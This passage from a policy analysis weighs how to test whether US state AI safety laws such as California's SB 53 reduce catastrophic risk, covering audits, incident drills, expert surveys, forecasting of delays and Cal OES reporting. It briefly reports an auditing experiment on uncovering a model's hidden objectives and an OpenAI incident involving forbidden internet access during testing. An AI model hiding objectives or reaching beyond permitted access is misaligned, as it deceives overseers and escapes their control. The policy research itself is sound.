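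Auditors can confirm that a company ran a promised test more easily than they can confirm the conclusion the test was meant to support. Seth and Sankarapu classify SB 53 as relying on evidence that outside verifiers cannot check with their usual access. A clean audit would therefore be good evidence that the company kept its commitments but weak evidence that its model has no hidden objective.

European rules complicate all of these comparisons, and the American rules will keep changing. New York's act starts in January 2027, as do Illinois's state disclosure and whistleblower requirements. California must publish criteria for independent verification organizations by May 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties start in January 2028. If California widens its definition of a critical safety incident, reports will rise even if nothing else changes. Researchers could account for that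 by classifying every incident under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

### Learning more from a few cases

With so few companies, a detailed study of one decision may be more informative than a comparison of averages. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on its Astra model is a good candidate. An investigator with access to the company's records would date the finding, the first proposal to pause, any advice from lawyers, and the final decision. The law probably mattered if staff cited the framework before they decided and someone who wanted to continue gave way because of it, but probably didn't if the framework first appears in the announcement.

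Suppose a memo citing the legal duty would exist in 60 percent of cases where the law changed the decision and 20 percent of cases where it did not, since lawyers cite laws out of habit. Finding the memo would give a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise an undecided investigator's confidence that the law changed the decision from 50 to 75 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why one good document can be better evidence about a decision than ten years without a catastrophe are about the law. Investigators should pick decisions at random from a pool that includes launches that went ahead despite a warning, because companies would otherwise offer their most flattering examples.

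The document studies would be more reliable if the experts scoring the frameworks didn't know which ones came after the law. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers knew about the law when they gave their ratings. Researchers could remove names and dates from old and new frameworks and shuffle them before the experts score them. Some experts would recognize a company's style, but they would find it harder to favor one period.

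Auditors can also be tested on problems they haven't been told about. In an experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objectives, and those with tools for examining its internal workings did much better than a team denied access to data. A regulator could similarly plant faults in a company's test records and count how many the company's auditor found. If the auditor found 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, there would be about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults in total, assuming that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

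Incident drills could measure whether staff escalate warning signs. At OpenAI, staff who saw forbidden internet access did not alert the people leading the incident response. Cal OES or an outside evaluator could send a team a realistic false alert and time how long it took to reach someone with authority to stop the test. Because one company has many teams, drills would also help address the shortage of companies to study. Suppose 20 randomly chosen teams work under SB 53's current definition of an incident and another 20 under a broader one. If 6 teams in the first group and 15 in the second escalated the alert, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Teams that suspected a drill would behave unusually well, so the comparison between groups would be more reliable than either group's response time on its own.

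### What experts expect

Expert opinion on transparency rules is mixed. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, surveyed 24 U.S. experts in three rounds in January and February 2025, before SB 53 became law. Of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, the experts found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least. They were not very optimistic about any of the 11, and they became more skeptical about the feasibility of most over the three rounds.

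SB 53 fits these categories awkwardly, because it makes disclosure mandatory but leaves the standards to companies. The result only mildly supports California's approach, and it gives reason for caution about Illinois's. Experts in another survey, which covered 27 measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI, were more favorable to outside scrutiny. Incident reporting, pre-deployment risk assessments and pre-deployment outside audits stood out, each with more than 60 percent agreement across four areas of risk. The two surveys asked different questions, and an expert can believe that audits would work while doubting that a legislature could design good ones.

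Some people who don't want strict regulation also support transparency rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, the center-right think tank where Rinehart works, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But this policy judgment includes no estimate of how much risk the laws remove.

Conditional forecasts could provide such an estimate. Forecasters would give the probability of a serious AI incident by 2030 if AB 1 passes, and the probability if it fails. The difference would reflect more than the bill's effect, because legislators are more likely to pass a strict bill after a frightening year. Forecasters who believe the bill would help might still say 12 percent if it passes and 10 percent if it fails, because its passage would itself be a sign of danger. It would be better to ask them directly how much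 the bill would change the risk, and to add questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a large developer will say publicly that it delayed a release because of its framework. Their accuracy on these questions would show how far to trust their estimate of the bill's effect.

### Modelling a safety measure

Forecasting models can estimate the effect of a visible safety measure. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model (pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put a six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate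 is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

The same model gives larger effects for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI system for AI research. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The length of the delay depends on the milestone, and Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions.

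These results suggest caution in counting delayed releases as evidence for SB 53. On this estimate, even a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7 percent of that time, or two to three days. The delay might still be worthwhile if the company used it to fix a security hole, a benefit that a model of capabilities leaves out. A comparable model of SB 53 would require data on how often a disclosure duty changes a decision, which nobody has measured.

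Disclosure could improve such models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, with an independent auditor checking the figures. It roughly estimates that capping the share for capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year. Even without a cap, the disclosures would show whether companies devoted a larger share of their computing power to safety after a law took effect, and these shares could be compared across companies.

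### What each hypothesis predicts

Nearly every outcome is ambiguous by itself, but three hypotheses about the laws predict different combinations.

| Outcome | The laws reduce risk | The laws add only paperwork | The laws make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | More numerical limits and promised tests | Longer documents with no more checkable promises | Fewer limits and fewer promised tests |
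| Kept commitments | Companies keep more promises without making easier ones | No change from before 2026 | The percentage rises because companies delete hard promises |
| Time from incident to report | Falls because staff notice and escalate sooner | Reports meet the deadline, but detection is no faster | Staff avoid recording what they have noticed |
| Capture rate | Rises as legislators close gaps that reports exposed | Stays near zero | Seems to rise as companies stop volunteering other incidents |
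| Repeat incidents | Fewer per hour of testing | No change | More, because staff avoid writing down causes |
| Releases | Records trace some delays or changes to a required test | Delays are no more common than before | Fewer findings, because companies test less |
| Security | Companies stop more staged attacks by a fixed opponent | No change beyond the existing trend | Companies stop fewer because specialists have moved to compliance work |
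| State action | Officials act on something only a filing revealed | Officials act on news reports | Officials cite reassuring filings as a reason not to act |

Someone who thinks the laws produce only paperwork should reconsider if investigators find that even two or three serious safeguards, at different companies, came about because staff cited a legal duty when resisting commercial pressure. An official decision that relied on a confidential report would be nearly as persuasive. A supporter of the laws should reconsider if the first Illinois audits find that broken commitments are widespread, or if by 2029 nobody can name a decision that a filing changed.

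The most worrying outcome would be that companies keep most of their promises but write vaguer frameworks and test less. They would look more compliant every year while the public learned less about their models. To detect this, researchers need to know how many dangerous-capability tests companies ran before the law. Companies could release those totals now without revealing any results.

Almost nobody should change their mind about whether these laws reduce catastrophic risk because of another year without a catastrophe, a rise or fall in the number of reports, or the mere fact that every large developer has published a framework.

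### What Cal OES would have to publish

The anonymized yearly summary could help test the law if Cal OES reported more than the total number of reports. Besides showing who filed them and how many fell below the threshold, Cal OES would need to break them down by the four kinds of incident and explain why any fell below the threshold. It should also say how many incidents were repeats, how many it referred to another agency, and whether anything changed as a result.

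Measuring time to report would require a small change to the incident form. The law requires the form to record the date of the incident, but not the date the company first noticed something wrong or the date it concluded that the event qualified as reportable. With all three dates, Cal OES could publish the median time companies took to detect an incident and the median time they took to report it.

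Cal OES could publish what share of the summaries of internal-use risk arrive on time while keeping the summaries themselves confidential. It knows when each one is due because a developer that does not file every three months must give the office its alternative schedule in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

To avoid identifying a company, Cal OES could combine figures from several years or give the incident reports to analysts who work for the Legislature. The analysts could check the full reports against the companies' public statements and publish only their conclusions. They would also need a 2026 baseline, so Cal OES should start keeping these figures before it writes its first summary in January.
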